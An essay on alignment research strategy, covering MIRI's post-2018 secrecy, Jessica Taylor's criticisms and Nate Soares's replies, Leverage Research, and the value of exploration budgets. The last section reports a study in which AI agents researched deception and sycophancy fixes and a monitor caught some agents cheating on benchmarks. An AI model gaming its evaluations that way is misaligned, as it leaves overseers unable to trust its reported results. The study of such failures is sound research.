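Under the nondisclosed-by-default policy, results would stay inside MIRI unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. The first reason Soares listed for this was that MIRI was in a hurry to reduce existential risk. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and he thought outsiders gained little from them. He compared MIRI's early work to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, who recorded his discoveries about electricity and magnetism over hundreds of pages. Most scientists could wait until James Clerk Maxwell had reduced those discoveries to a few equations.

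Another reason was that researchers were holding back from ideas that might help somebody build AGI. Checking whether an idea was safe to share took effort, so they tended to avoid such ideas altogether. They reported thinking more freely and brainstorming more widely at closed retreats, where everyone agreed to keep the discussion private. Privacy could therefore help exploration, because a researcher could follow a strange idea first and worry about publication later. The evidence for this was the researchers' own impressions, including Soares's, and a few days away from ordinary interruptions might have helped them anyway.

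The fear of helping AGI developers matters most if timelines are long, because developers would have decades to turn new theory from MIRI into more capable systems. If deep learning was already close to AGI in 2018, the theory would probably come too late to change how they built it. Soares wrote that MIRI's staff disagreed considerably about timelines, and that he wouldn't be comfortable with a plan that was safe only if timelines were short. Belief in short timelines therefore explains only part of the policy, which was also a hedge against long ones.

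Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess new researchers, get less outside scientific criticism, and give donors less evidence about whether its work deserved their money. Other groups would also miss ideas they could have used. He still thought the policy would significantly speed up MIRI's own research.

Whether it did depends partly on how quickly MIRI could recognise a mistake without outside critics. Suppose a team has six years left and has chosen a direction that won't work. If it publishes as it goes, it discovers the mistake after two years and has four years for something better. If it works in private, it gets through 20% more research each year but discovers the mistake later. If the discovery comes eight months later, the two approaches break even, because three years and four months of faster work equals four years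 at the ordinary speed. If the team has only four years in total, a delay of four months cancels the gain. A close deadline therefore makes faster work attractive but also leaves less time to recover from a mistake that an outsider might have noticed.

### Limited progress

In 2020 MIRI announced that the research directions it began in 2017, which its leaders had been most excited about, had made "limited progress" that year. MIRI called its progress to date slow and was considering changes of strategy, and its research leaders were shifting much of their attention to finding more promising paths. Taylor (2021) quotes the announcement in *Occupational Infohazards*, her second post about the organisation.

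A direction can fail even if choosing it was reasonable, and MIRI's leaders deserve credit for admitting the disappointment and starting to look elsewhere after about three years. But they had published little about the work, so other researchers could not easily tell whether it had gone slowly because the ideas were wrong or because they needed more time or different people. Someone else looking for an alternative to gradient descent might repeat an approach that MIRI had already found useless, or avoid one that was nearly working.

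In late 2021 Soares wrote that he knew of no plan for achieving a very good future that he thought had much hope. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research, because it thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its leaders had earlier hurried their research because they believed the deadline was close. For the same reason they now tried to gain time, as Lifland and colleagues later did.

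MIRI's leaders may well have been closer to the truth about timing than Taylor was. She recalls them saying in 2017 that AGI would probably arrive in less than 20 years, and many forecasts made in 2026 support that. But their new research made little progress, so even if they were right about timing, that did not mean they had picked a direction that would work in time.

### What Taylor saw, heard and inferred

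Taylor turned down a job at Google to join MIRI, where she helped develop its 2016 procedure for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. She published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021) after reading Zoe Curzi's account of another organisation, Leverage Research. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) was a nonprofit that taught reasoning techniques and had close ties to MIRI. Most of Taylor's post is critical, but she called the research very fun for a time and did not regret choosing MIRI over Google or a university.

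Some of her evidence about timelines is second-hand. Early in 2017 she attended an AI conference at Asilomar, California, where another guest spoke of a "short timelines bug" going around. Apparently a prominent researcher was persuading people that human-level AGI would arrive in 5 to 15 years. Taylor wrote that leaders at MIRI and CFAR shortened their timelines too. One person told her he had noticed that his estimates only ever moved earlier, and had decided to make the whole change at once.

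Many of Taylor's colleagues began secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. She and others were told not to ask one another what they were working on, because someone with a secret project might have to reveal that it existed. Instead, they were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who would put people doing similar work in touch.

Taylor disagreed with MIRI's leaders about when AGI would arrive and how much to say in public. She reported that people tried hard to convince her that AGI was probably coming soon and that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in general terms. Someone told her that expecting AGI later meant thinking she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. She described this person only as a member of the community, so the remark is weak evidence about MIRI's management. She later added that Yudkowsky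 would strongly reject settling a question that way.

She also wanted to publish a blog post estimating when AI would be developed. People discouraged her, arguing that a real discussion among rationalists, a community that included many of MIRI's staff, would make AI come sooner. This is one of her most relevant claims, because anyone choosing between a two-year project and a ten-year project needs a forecast, and discouraging forecasts makes that choice harder to examine. The warning is some reason not to publish a detailed argument that AGI is close, but much less reason not to publish an argument that it is far away, unless that argument names the missing pieces.

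Taylor's claims about causes and motives are inferences. She believed that shorter timelines had caused the secrecy, and Soares's 2018 explanation gives her some support because the first reason he gave was urgency. But he also gave reasons that don't depend on short timelines. In *Occupational Infohazards* she went further, arguing that MIRI was in effect asking researchers and donors to submit to its leaders' personal authority, because the information they needed to judge the secrecy was itself secret. The difficulty she describes is serious whatever the leaders intended, but it doesn't show that they adopted secrecy to gain authority.

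Taylor wrote that MIRI imposed less time pressure than Leverage did, and that she had no trouble with overfilled calendars. The pressure she described came from the importance of the work. As she noticed ways in which other people were not up to solving alignment, she took on more and more responsibility for it in her mind, until she felt that solving it was uniquely her job. A person who believes this may find it hard to spend a year on an uncertain idea, even if no manager is hurrying her.

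She connected this feeling to Curzi's "rarity narrative", the belief that a few special people can do what nobody else can. By her account, MIRI's task was to complete a theory of safe AI before the rest of the world developed AGI, and people said part of its advantage was that it was really trying. Taylor didn't object to such beliefs in general, since some small groups do change history, but she thought these beliefs could make a group less willing to learn from outsiders and push people to attempt, or pretend to attempt, work beyond their abilities.

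### Did MIRI block alternative research?

Taylor did not report that anyone forbade her to pursue an alternative alignment direction or moved her off one. MIRI continued its older agenda, added new ones and offered to fund more. Her account is much better evidence that people discouraged certain disagreements and restricted the exchange of ideas than that they blocked alternative directions.

The nearest thing to a blocked alternative was Taylor's strategic proposal to try to convince researchers at DeepMind, the leading AI company, to care about alignment. She recalled that Soares and Yudkowsky called this naive, because DeepMind wouldn't stop dangerous research even if someone gave it good reasons. As she understood them, it therefore made sense for MIRI to develop early components of AGI itself and compete. Soares later clarified that even if persuasion was possible, it might take too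 long, which made urgency a direct reason to reject the proposal.

He may have been right that MIRI's staff had better uses for their time. In 2018 he argued that most of the world's work motivated by AGI safety was already outreach, and that MIRI was better suited to research. Taylor replied that one written argument can reach many people, so persuasion can spread faster than it would through a series of private conversations. They disagreed about how quickly each approach could work, and they might have learned something from a small trial. For example, MIRI could have sent ten DeepMind researchers an explanation of one alignment problem and seen whether any of them started working on it.

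Restricting what researchers may tell each other can hold back research that nobody has rejected. Suppose one researcher has half of a useful idea and a colleague has the other half. If neither may ask about the other's work, they depend on an executive to notice the connection. Twelve researchers make 66 possible pairs, and the executive has to recognise a promising match in mathematics he may not have had time to study. Staff also can't volunteer for a project they haven't heard of, or warn its leader that they tried something similar two years ago.

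Isolation might have helped good but unlucky methods survive for longer. This sometimes happened in Zollman's simulations when scientists saw fewer of their colleagues' results, but those scientists still received honest reports from their neighbours and chose their own methods. Under the rule Taylor described, the executive would know about far more projects than anyone else, so his opinion could influence all of them.

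The rule also fits poorly with the reasons Soares gave in 2018. He hoped the nondisclosure policy would let researchers share an idea inside MIRI first and consider its dangers only before releasing it more widely. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field* describes a similar ideal of a central organisation that is "open on the inside, closed to the outside", and says MIRI had not lived up to its potential. Taylor thought the rule against asking colleagues was bad enough to complain about, but said MIRI might have changed it afterwards, so by late 2018 staff may have been freer to talk to one another than when she left.

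Readers disagreed about how unusual such a rule is. One thought it made no sense to keep secrets from colleagues who understood the dangers, since they needed to talk to each other to make progress. Another answered that military and intelligence organisations routinely tell people only what they need for their own work, because any employee may make a mistake and each extra person who knows a secret adds to the risk. A third pointed out that by the time an organisation knows it has a dangerous secret, it may be too late to design a policy. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, said this part of Taylor's account concerned her most. She accepted that an organisation might need to keep some secrets from part of its staff, but the restrictions Taylor described seemed very extreme to her.

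The comparison with intelligence work is limited, because an officer who copies a list of agents' names knows what she is protecting, while MIRI's researchers were trying to form new concepts, which depends more on conversation. Secrecy inside MIRI would be easiest to justify for a specific result that someone had already judged dangerous, and hardest to justify for the mere fact that a colleague was working on something.

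### Soares's replies

Soares replied in October 2021 that Taylor was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, but that she had misunderstood him in some conversations. He had hesitated to reply because people may not criticise an employer if they expect it to dispute what they say. He praised her research and said he was sorry that her time at MIRI had ended badly. Taylor thanked him and updated her post with a link to his reply.

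Soares's main example was a plan Taylor described as part of MIRI's thinking. A limited AI would design very small machines that would make it possible to copy a human mind into a computer, and a small group could then use this to end the dangerous period. Taylor had written that Soares often spoke of the need for such a plan. Soares said that he would have called it "my current best concrete idea", and that he was not particularly confident in it. He wanted a concrete plan because it gave people something specific to think about. He said that by "we" he had meant humanity, and that he encouraged every team working towards AGI to think about such plans. Taylor replied that she had meant the plan only as an example.

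Employees can easily mistake a director's best guess for a settled plan. He might say over lunch that his best idea has a small chance of working and that he would welcome a better one. But if he describes it often, tells newcomers why other plans fail and hires people to work on parts of it, his staff may reasonably treat it as decided. Someone with an alternative then expects a hard argument that the director never intended to have. He could prevent some of this by giving a probability that the idea will work and naming two or three alternatives he takes seriously.

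Soares answered Taylor's second post in December, after asking her whether she minded a critical reply. He wrote that many of her claims seemed "rooted in truth, but weirdly distorted", and he corrected her account of conversations in which she had named him.

The most useful of these exchanges for judging pressure over timelines was about whether the pieces needed for AGI already existed. Taylor recalled Soares telling her that they were probably already out there and that she could work out how to combine them. He gave no details, on the grounds that sharing them would be dangerous. She found the task ridiculous and concluded that she was supposed to pretend to have dangerous knowledge. Soares remembered her arguing that AGI would not come in their lifetimes, a claim he thought was confident enough to need positive evidence. When she seemed not to respond to this point, he said in exasperation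 that for all anyone knew, researchers had already published the missing insights. He explained that he had not meant that this was likely, or that either of them could design a working AGI. Taylor added his explanation to her post, but thought that her interpretation had been reasonable at the time.

Soares and Taylor may both be reporting honestly. Soares had a fair point that not knowing how to build AGI doesn't show it is far off, and it was reasonable for Taylor to want evidence from anyone who implied it was near. But he was her boss and wouldn't discuss details he thought dangerous, so she had no good way to tell whether he was making a logical point or hinting at private knowledge. Two researchers with equal standing and no secrets could probably have cleared up the misunderstanding quickly.

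Soares and Taylor also remembered the origin of the secrecy differently. Soares recalled that several researchers had wanted to do private work, and that the staff then argued at length about what should be private, including results, research directions and even the names of the people on each project. At one point he wanted everyone to stop debating this and return to research, so he told them to come to him if they were having trouble. Taylor specifically remembered hearing a rule at a meeting as an instruction from above. She acknowledged that not everyone remembered it, but said Yudkowsky had not disputed its existence when they discussed it recently.

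If Soares remembers correctly, some people may have come to treat an offer of help as a rule, whereas if Taylor does, MIRI gave an order that at least one researcher contested. Either way, the staff spent a lot of time deciding what they could say to each other, yet MIRI later gave speed as a reason for secrecy. Taylor herself objected that MIRI seemed to put secrecy ahead of a decent pace of research.

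The second-hand reports were the least reliable part of Taylor's account. She had written that Soares was unhappy that a particular critic of MIRI was distracting its employees. Soares said he did not know which conversation she meant. He remembered asking a researcher whether he really wanted to be having long office conversations with a different visitor, and leaving them alone when the researcher said yes. Taylor corrected the post and said she didn't remember who had told her it was the critic.

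### Leaders, critics and other staff

Taylor gave another example of discouraged dissent involving the same critic. She wrote that Anna Salamon, then head of CFAR and later on MIRI's board, objected that the critic was causing someone at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". As Taylor understood it, Salamon feared that people would lose motivation if they no longer agreed on a leader. Salamon said years later that she had been concerned about bias because the critic was giving people reasons to think less of Yudkowsky and none to think more of him.

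If the problem was one-sided criticism, Salamon could have responded by giving the other side, but if it was that people might stop agreeing on a leader, even accurate criticism would have seemed harmful. Taylor remembered the conversation as about leadership, but admitted that some of these events had confused her at the time.

A MIRI employee in a non-technical job criticised *Occupational Infohazards* at length. He had not worked there at the same time as Taylor and was not speaking for MIRI. He found her summary vague and misleading, and said that reading the rest made things worse, because she mixed what had happened with her interpretation of it. Another comment in the same discussion suggested that, instead of writing that someone "said X", she could write that the person had said things she interpreted to mean X.

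This is good advice for anyone using her posts as evidence. Her most reliable statements are about events she took part in, such as complaining about a rule or hearing people argue against publishing a forecast. Her summaries of what others meant need more caution, and several of the people involved rejected them. The employee wasn't there in 2017, so his criticism can't establish what happened then.

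Taylor thought that MIRI had produced far fewer good publications since 2017, and she doubted that its private research was as good as its earlier public work, though she wondered whether disillusionment had made her exaggerate the change. Another participant, who did not share her view of AGI and thought fairly short timelines were justified, agreed that something important had been lost around 2017. This suggests that her criticism of MIRI did not depend on her view of AGI. A policy of not publishing would also reduce the number of publications, so the decline can't show that the private work was worse.

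### The dispute over causes

In October 2017, about four months after leaving MIRI, Taylor had a severe mental health crisis. She thought conditions around MIRI and CFAR had contributed to it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, replied that she had left out important context. He said she belonged to a circle of people who were deeply suspicious of MIRI and of society's institutions generally, and he thought the circle's influence explained her crisis and some other people's better than MIRI did. He admitted he did not have hard evidence for every point. He later added that the circle's central figure disputed his account and that the two of them were still trying to work out the details.

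Taylor answered in December that many things had contributed and that this circle was a small part. Before she talked to the circle's members, she already thought people around her were acting harmfully, and she found it a relief to discuss this with them. She put more weight on her work, which required her to think seriously about terrible outcomes, and on secrecy, which often prevented her from discussing them. She repeatedly warned against blaming individuals for what she saw as features of the situation.

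Nobody can settle from these posts what caused Taylor's illness, but the argument about urgency doesn't depend on the answer. MIRI might have told its researchers not to ask about each other's projects even if Alexander was entirely right about the causes. Nor would it follow that MIRI had neglected a better research direction if Taylor was entirely right. Alexander's reply gives readers a reason to be careful with her impressions of other people's motives in 2017, since she was talking to MIRI's critics and under great stress, but less reason to doubt the instructions and conversations that Soares also remembered in some form.

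The dispute also changed how readers received her criticism. Taylor reported that her first post had a score above 200 on the forum before Alexander replied. By December it had fallen to 61, while his comment stood at 382. Readers may have been right to think that she had omitted something they needed to know, but many of her claims about secrecy and timelines had nothing to do with her health, and they also lost prominence. A researcher who saw this might decide to describe a bad rule without mentioning how it affected her, or not to write about it at all.

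### Thomas Kwa's account

Thomas Kwa, who joined MIRI five years after Taylor left, described a different arrangement in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023). He worked there from September 2022 to September 2023, full-time until March and quarter-time after that. His team began with three people and grew to six. Soares mentored them loosely, spending about four hours a day with them one week in every six. Assuming a five-day week, that is about 20 hours every six weeks, so they did most of their work without him.

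Kwa's team therefore seems to have had plenty of room to work independently, but loose supervision does not guarantee a wide choice of directions. A mentor can still choose the question, leave the team to work on it alone for five weeks, and spend the sixth explaining why he thinks the answer is wrong.

Kwa discussed his experience in a public dialogue the same year he finished. Taylor waited more than four years and said fear was a large part of the reason. This may mean that criticising MIRI had become easier, perhaps partly because Taylor had already done it and Soares had answered her politely. But two people are too few to tell, and their experiences were very different.

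In reply to *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, one reader strongly defended investing in early-stage deconfusion and disputed many of Kwa's specific claims against it. But the reader accepted that nobody has an obvious answer to what researchers should do about an opaque and possibly intractable problem, and that it made sense for Kwa to work on more concrete problems if deconfusion had not seemed useful to him. The two were openly disputing the assumption on which MIRI had based both its old and its new directions in 2018, and neither had to claim secret knowledge to do so.

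## Leverage Research: pressure from a claim to have the only workable plan

Jessica Taylor wrote about MIRI after reading Zoe Curzi's account of Leverage Research, a nonprofit that worked mainly on psychology rather than alignment. Critics described a belief among Leverage's members about who could save the world, which is different from a belief about how soon someone must save it. Leverage therefore helps to separate the pressure that comes from each belief, which is hard to do at an organisation with short AI timelines.

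### What Leverage was before 2019

Geoff Anders founded Leverage in 2011 and led it. Its early members worried about problems such as global poverty, totalitarianism and nuclear war. According to Larissa Hesketh-Rowe's *Updates from Leverage Research* (2019), they thought humanity had to understand people, institutions and research much better before it could solve these problems. Hesketh-Rowe had just joined to help with communications and had not worked there during the years she described.

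Anders had a theory of psychology called Connection Theory, which models the mind and the structure of a person's beliefs. Leverage's researchers developed it further, along with techniques for examining one's own thoughts and overcoming mental blocks. They also studied group dynamics and past civilisations.

When Anders discussed Connection Theory on the forum LessWrong in 2012, Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what it predicted that ordinary cognitive science did not. Anders replied, roughly, that it made no new general predictions, but that a detailed map of one person's beliefs allowed good predictions about that person. Another reader pointed out that having that much information about someone would improve predictions whether or not the theory was true. In 2013 Leverage redesigned its website and left out its paper on the evidence for the theory.

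By Hesketh-Rowe's account, Leverage explored a great deal. Its early researchers were free to study whatever seemed interesting, and teams formed around the topics people wanted to work on together. Teams followed a topic until it looked too hard or too dangerous, or until they had shown that something was possible. They put little effort into telling outsiders what they found, partly because some of it seemed dangerous to share but often because explaining it took time.

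### The accounts of 2021

In September 2021, when Anders was seeking money for a new project, an anonymous author published *Common knowledge about Leverage Research 1.0* on LessWrong. The author had befriended a few members between 2016 and 2018, and wanted to record what people who socialized with them already knew.

According to the post, members thought that only Leverage had a plan that could possibly work, and that nobody outside it could save the world. The plan was to discover theories of human behaviour and civilisation while building power, and eventually to take over the government of the United States or the world, so that humanity would coordinate better. Many members thought Anders was one of the best theorists in the world. The post gives no date by which any of this had to happen.

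This is a friend's summary of what the group believed. The author didn't quote Anders or anyone else telling members that other organisations would fail, and a story can circulate widely in a group without everyone believing it. One reader was surprised that such a confident view could have been widespread, unless members knew of many powerful allies unknown to outsiders.

Some arrangements described in the post would have made disagreement risky whatever people believed. Paid members were expected to have sessions with a trainer who both judged their work and acted as something like their therapist. In most jobs, a researcher who began to suspect that a university group had a better theory of motivation than Connection Theory could talk this over with a therapist before deciding whether to tell her manager. Here she would be talking to both at once, and her trainer could treat the doubt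 as a mental block to overcome.

Leverage also asked members to sign an agreement that barred them from publishing almost anything. The author knew of someone who was sternly reprimanded for starting a personal blog on unrelated subjects without permission. A reader asked to see the wording, because if the agreement stopped former staff even from saying they had disliked working there, outsiders would get a distorted picture.

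Curzi, a former researcher at Leverage, published *My Experience with Leverage Research* on 13 October. The "rarity narrative" that Taylor connected with her own time at MIRI comes from this account.

In the forum discussion *Zoe Curzi's Experience with Leverage Research*, a man who had spent a couple of months at Leverage in 2014 said he could confirm much of Curzi's account and that the rest fitted his impression of the group. He recalled that members planned to study how to change their own psychology, turn themselves into people like Elon Musk, and take over the world. He said they expected this to work because they considered Anders a legendary theorist and believed Connection Theory had "solved psychology".

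He wrote that members "worked" (his quotation marks) about 80 hours a week, and that the long hours were supposed to show how powerful the group's productivity coaching was. If so, members had a reason to work 80 hours even if they thought they had a century to save the world, because anyone who worked 40 would have been evidence against the coaching.

His memories support Curzi's account of the long hours and the group's isolation, but he stayed only briefly, seven years before he wrote. He hadn't come across a nondisclosure agreement. Leverage may have introduced its agreement later, or may not have asked a visitor to sign one.

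### What Leverage and its defenders answered

Leverage's first long public explanation came before these accounts. Hesketh-Rowe wrote in 2019 that Leverage had been decentralised, with no managers directing its research. As it grew, its teams found it harder to coordinate and seemed to need much more central direction. But the teams had developed their own cultures and plans, and many people had joined because they could choose their own research. Leverage formally disbanded the old collaboration that year. Many of the teams became independent organisations, and a smaller Leverage turned to studying how new sciences begin.

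One participant in the forum discussion took the departures and the change of subject as a tacit admission that the old methods had not worked well. The coordination problems Hesketh-Rowe described could explain both just as well.

She also acknowledged mistakes in how Leverage had treated other organisations. Its leaders had decided that other groups in effective altruism, the movement to do good as effectively as possible, wouldn't do enough to help the movement grow. Leverage ran conferences and found allies on its own, when it should have kept trying to talk to those groups. It had also explained its work so poorly that outsiders had many questions and concerns, and some staff felt attacked and became defensive. Her statement supports the critics' view that Leverage had stopped expecting much from others, although she didn't say that it believed only Leverage could succeed.

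In October 2021 an anonymous former employee described a very positive experience. This person enjoyed the freedom to do independent research, felt no pressure to take part in the psychological techniques, and several times opted out of training and experiments on group dynamics. Corabi, a philosophy professor who had volunteered at Leverage on and off since it began, was troubled by the anonymous post and also wrote about his experience. He was hardly a neutral witness, since he was a longtime friend of Anders and discussed the idea with him before writing, but he didn't depend on a trainer's good opinion as an employee would.

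Leverage's former head of operations published the longest defence, "In Defense of Attempting Hard Things", in December. She believed that an untrained group had discovered a remarkable amount about the mind in a few years. She wrote that the group had been deliberately exploring theories, though this looked like unproductive delusion from outside, and that the work moved too fast for anyone not closely involved to follow.

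That may be an honest description of fast research, but it leaves outsiders unable to tell a breakthrough from a mistake. Anders has since accepted a test that doesn't depend on insiders. He bet a sceptic $100, payable to charity, that by October 2032 a paper based mainly on Leverage's work before 2019 would have at least 100 citations from people who had never worked there.

The former head of operations acknowledged that the break-up had hurt people badly. Members had relied on Leverage for their friends, income, social acceptance and hopes of doing good. She advised leaders of ambitious projects to encourage people to meet as many of their personal goals as possible elsewhere, because conflict grows when everything a person wants depends on the project. The same applies to dissent. According to the anonymous post, perhaps half of the members lived in a building that Leverage ran, so someone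 who fell out with colleagues over a research plan might still have had to see them at home.

Anders also promised a letter about harms from the psychology research and from the way he had structured the organisation. In April 2022, Leverage published a report on its own inquiry into people's experiences.

### What the accounts have in common

Critics and defenders agree that Leverage was unusually ambitious, that psychology was central to its work, and that it shared little of its research. They disagree about how free its members were. Both may be right about the people they knew, since team leaders in a decentralised group can differ in whether they welcome objections. The anonymous author knew former members who felt severely harmed and others who thought Leverage had been a deeply worthwhile experiment, and declined to judge its overall effect.

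People on both sides were also afraid to speak. The person who wrote the September post didn't want to become known for writing things that Leverage might find unflattering. The 2014 visitor had posted criticisms anonymously in 2018 to avoid trouble with friends who were more involved. The contented former employee also stayed anonymous, fearing that readers outside Leverage would be hostile to anything nuanced or positive.

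When the group dissolved, members also made an information agreement, whose first item was to be generally positive about each other. Leverage later published the agreement and said it had relied more on social pressure than on law. Readers asked Anders to release people from it explicitly, because former members who still felt bound by it could praise Leverage more easily than criticise it.

In *The Story Behind 'The Inside Story Of Leverage Research 1.0'* (2026), Laurenson describes the former members of Leverage as still deeply divided over which parts of its history need telling. She is a journalist and a friend of many of them, and some were already angry about what she planned to include in her long article on Leverage, which came out on 1 July.

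### Being the only hope and being short of time

An organisation can turn down an alternative because it believes "only we can do this" or because it believes "there is no time". In the earlier example of a two-month trial, a close deadline reduces the months left but doesn't affect the chance that the new direction is good. People who think nobody else's plan can work put that chance close to zero. At 1%, the trial is worthwhile only if the deadline is at least 22 years away, and at zero it is never worthwhile.

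Suppose the nine researchers at an institute expect dangerous AI in about 60 years, but believe that nobody else understands the problem. They go home at five. One of them, Nadia, reads a paper by a university group and thinks its approach is better than theirs. Her colleagues have plenty of time to read it, but none of them do, because they assume that outsiders can't have found anything important. When she considers moving to the university, they are shocked that she would give up on saving the world. Yet when she asks for four years to develop a strange idea of her own at the institute, the director agrees the same afternoon.

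A second invented organisation has ten researchers who expect dangerous AI in three years. Its director thinks two rival groups have plans as good as hers. Tom, who works for her, suggests adopting one of those plans. She agrees it may be slightly better but says no, because retraining the staff would take eight of their remaining 36 months. She offers to recommend him to the rival group if he would rather work there. She also refuses his request for four years to develop his own idea, because he would finish a year too late.

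New forecasts and new evidence about outsiders would affect the two organisations differently. If everyone learned that AI would take 40 years longer than they had thought, Nadia's institute would still ignore the university group, but Tom's director would probably approve both of his proposals. If each organisation instead sent an outside group a hard problem that it had solved but not published, and the outsiders solved it in a month, Nadia's colleagues would have a strong reason to read the paper. Tom's director would be no more willing to switch, because she already thought well of her rivals.

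An organisation whose members believe it is the only hope can still explore different ideas internally. Nadia got her four years, and Leverage's researchers studied many subjects. The belief makes people discount ideas from outside and treat leaving as desertion, but it narrows the organisation's research only if members also believe that only one particular plan can work. The anonymous author attributed both beliefs to Leverage, whereas Hesketh-Rowe described teams with their own plans.

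Believing that timelines are short can also lead a group to believe it is the only hope. If it takes five years to build a capable research group and only three remain, only existing groups can help, and if there is just one, it is the only hope. Its leaders can find out which belief leads them to dismiss newcomers by asking whether they would still do so if they had ten more years.

An organisation that truly is the only hope has more reason than others to welcome criticism. Suppose three independent groups each have a 20% chance of success, giving a 48.8% chance that at least one succeeds. If one group makes a fatal mistake that a critic could have caught, that chance falls to 36%, a loss of 12.8 percentage points. If there is only one group and it makes the same mistake, the chance falls from 20% to zero.

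Leaders who hold both beliefs can easily avoid such criticism. If a researcher asks for an outside review, her director can say it would take two months they don't have. If she finds a way to do it in a week, he can say nobody outside is qualified to review the work.

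## The case for keeping an exploration budget

A leader who rejects alternatives one at a time may have a good reason each time, since every researcher she moves leaves a gap in the main plan. If she instead sets an exploration budget, reserving three of her twenty researchers for other directions, she has to weigh a new idea only against other uses of those three people's time. The main plan loses their work even if every idea fails, so the budget needs a stronger justification than a general liking for open-mindedness.

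### When everyone makes the same bet

Suppose five organisations each back a different research direction with a 20% chance of success. If the directions succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67%. If all five back the same direction, and it depends on one doubtful assumption, the chance may stay close to 20%.

OpenAI used a similar argument to explain a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* acknowledges that today's dominant methods may not scale as the company expects. In that case, the field would need "foundational, conceptual, and uncorrelated work" from people outside the leading companies.

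The leading companies may already be making similar bets. *What just happened?*, an essay by a researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021, describes a "pragmatic alignment" outlook that spread through OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic. In this account, one early camp wanted to understand intelligence to build a safe AGI from scratch, and the other wanted to align systems like today's without waiting for that understanding. This division left out a third option, using a theory of intelligence to align neural networks. The author now favours this option and so is not neutral, but the example shows how a field can overlook one direction while arguing about two others.

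A leader can answer that the field needs variety but her own organisation doesn't have to provide it. OpenAI puts much of its internal effort into methods that scale with AI capabilities, and pays outsiders to explore other ideas. Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, thinks it would be a mistake for absolutely everyone to develop a strategy from scratch. He adds that if someone has pursued a direction for years without persuading anyone to join, it may be unproductive, though there can be other explanations.

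Relying on other groups is reasonable for a small organisation whose leaders can name a funded group already working on the alternative. The case for it is much weaker when the alternative requires frontier models and a lot of computing power, which OpenAI says independent researchers often lack. Large companies can explore some alternatives internally. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists separate Google DeepMind teams for interpretability, automated alignment research and "amplified oversight", which uses AI to help people supervise AI. But separate teams may still share an assumption. Before relying on other groups, a leader should work out which discovery would make her own direction fail, and check that the other groups' directions would still work if it did.

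### Unfinished work for later AI systems

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, disputed the urgency argument's assumption that people have to finish a new direction before the deadline. He argued that if AI systems capable of alignment research arrive in a few years, people can direct them to continue whatever agendas exist by then. Without such agendas, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to work on. He thought this applied especially to the mathematical theory of agents. His argument works even if long timelines are very unlikely.

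A mathematician with two years to work on a twenty-year problem probably won't solve it, but she can still leave precise definitions, a list of approaches that failed, and a test that any correct solution must pass.

Charbel-Raphaël, a commenter on the post, agreed that a half-finished paper would help a future AI researcher more than nothing. But he guessed that short timelines make long-term research ten times less useful, because researchers could spend the same hours on current models or policy. If the theory was wrong, handing it over might also entrench the mistake. In the earlier example of ten researchers with a year left, a tenfold discount would cut what the tenth person adds by working on the alternative from 3.0 percentage points to 0.3, less than the 0.4 she would add by working on the best bet.

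He also suspected motivated reasoning, since people who have invested years in theory naturally look for reasons why it still matters. A leader can check whether that suspicion fits a particular researcher, though it can't show that the argument is false. Readers of *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* pointed out that someone who expects to hand over her work should postpone the heavy engineering until AI makes it easy, and give priority to ways of verifying a solution. If her plans for next year are the same as before she heard the argument, she probably isn't acting on it.

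The readers also disagreed about who would direct the AI researchers. One thought company leaders would decide, so a direction they didn't respect would get nothing. Another answered that outsiders could use publicly available models for whatever they liked. A third replied that companies control most of the computing power, and others thought companies might keep their strongest models private. One of them wrote that if progress accelerated enough, a 90-day gap between developers could become as large as the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4.

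A harsher critic called Nesov's whole argument "cope", because people couldn't trust a misaligned AI to finish the research. That objection is serious, but it applies equally to any main plan that relies on automated alignment research. Nesov's argument justifies funding some unfinished theory, provided the researchers prepare it so that others can understand and continue it, and the organisation reserves computing power for that later stage.

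### Whether AI labour makes exploration cheaper

AI systems already do some alignment research. In August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reported an experiment on ten problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with harmful requests. Five agents running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read a shared survey of the literature, proposed ways to train a small model, tried them and shared the results with each other. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one GPU.

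The agents tried to improve results on three to five public benchmarks for each problem. A method's score on a benchmark was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed, so a method that raised a model from 40% to 85% closed three-quarters of the gap. Chen and colleagues combined these scores with a geometric mean, which falls to zero if one benchmark fails to improve. They rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

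The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, according to Anthropic's summary. The top method for each of the ten problems also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, but none of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported as the best came from those attempts.

They also collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours for each. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven problems the researchers had addressed, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best score was the highest of about 150 noisy measurements.

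Even so, an agent cost only about $4 an hour in model use, compared with $150 for a human researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours therefore cost about $960, excluding GPU time, which is less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours.

Attempts that take few resources are useful for exploration only if they differ from each other, and most of these were similar. For sycophancy, 98% of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach already prominent in the literature. For power seeking, 95% used one family of training methods. The variety of ideas stayed roughly flat or declined slightly as the scores rose.

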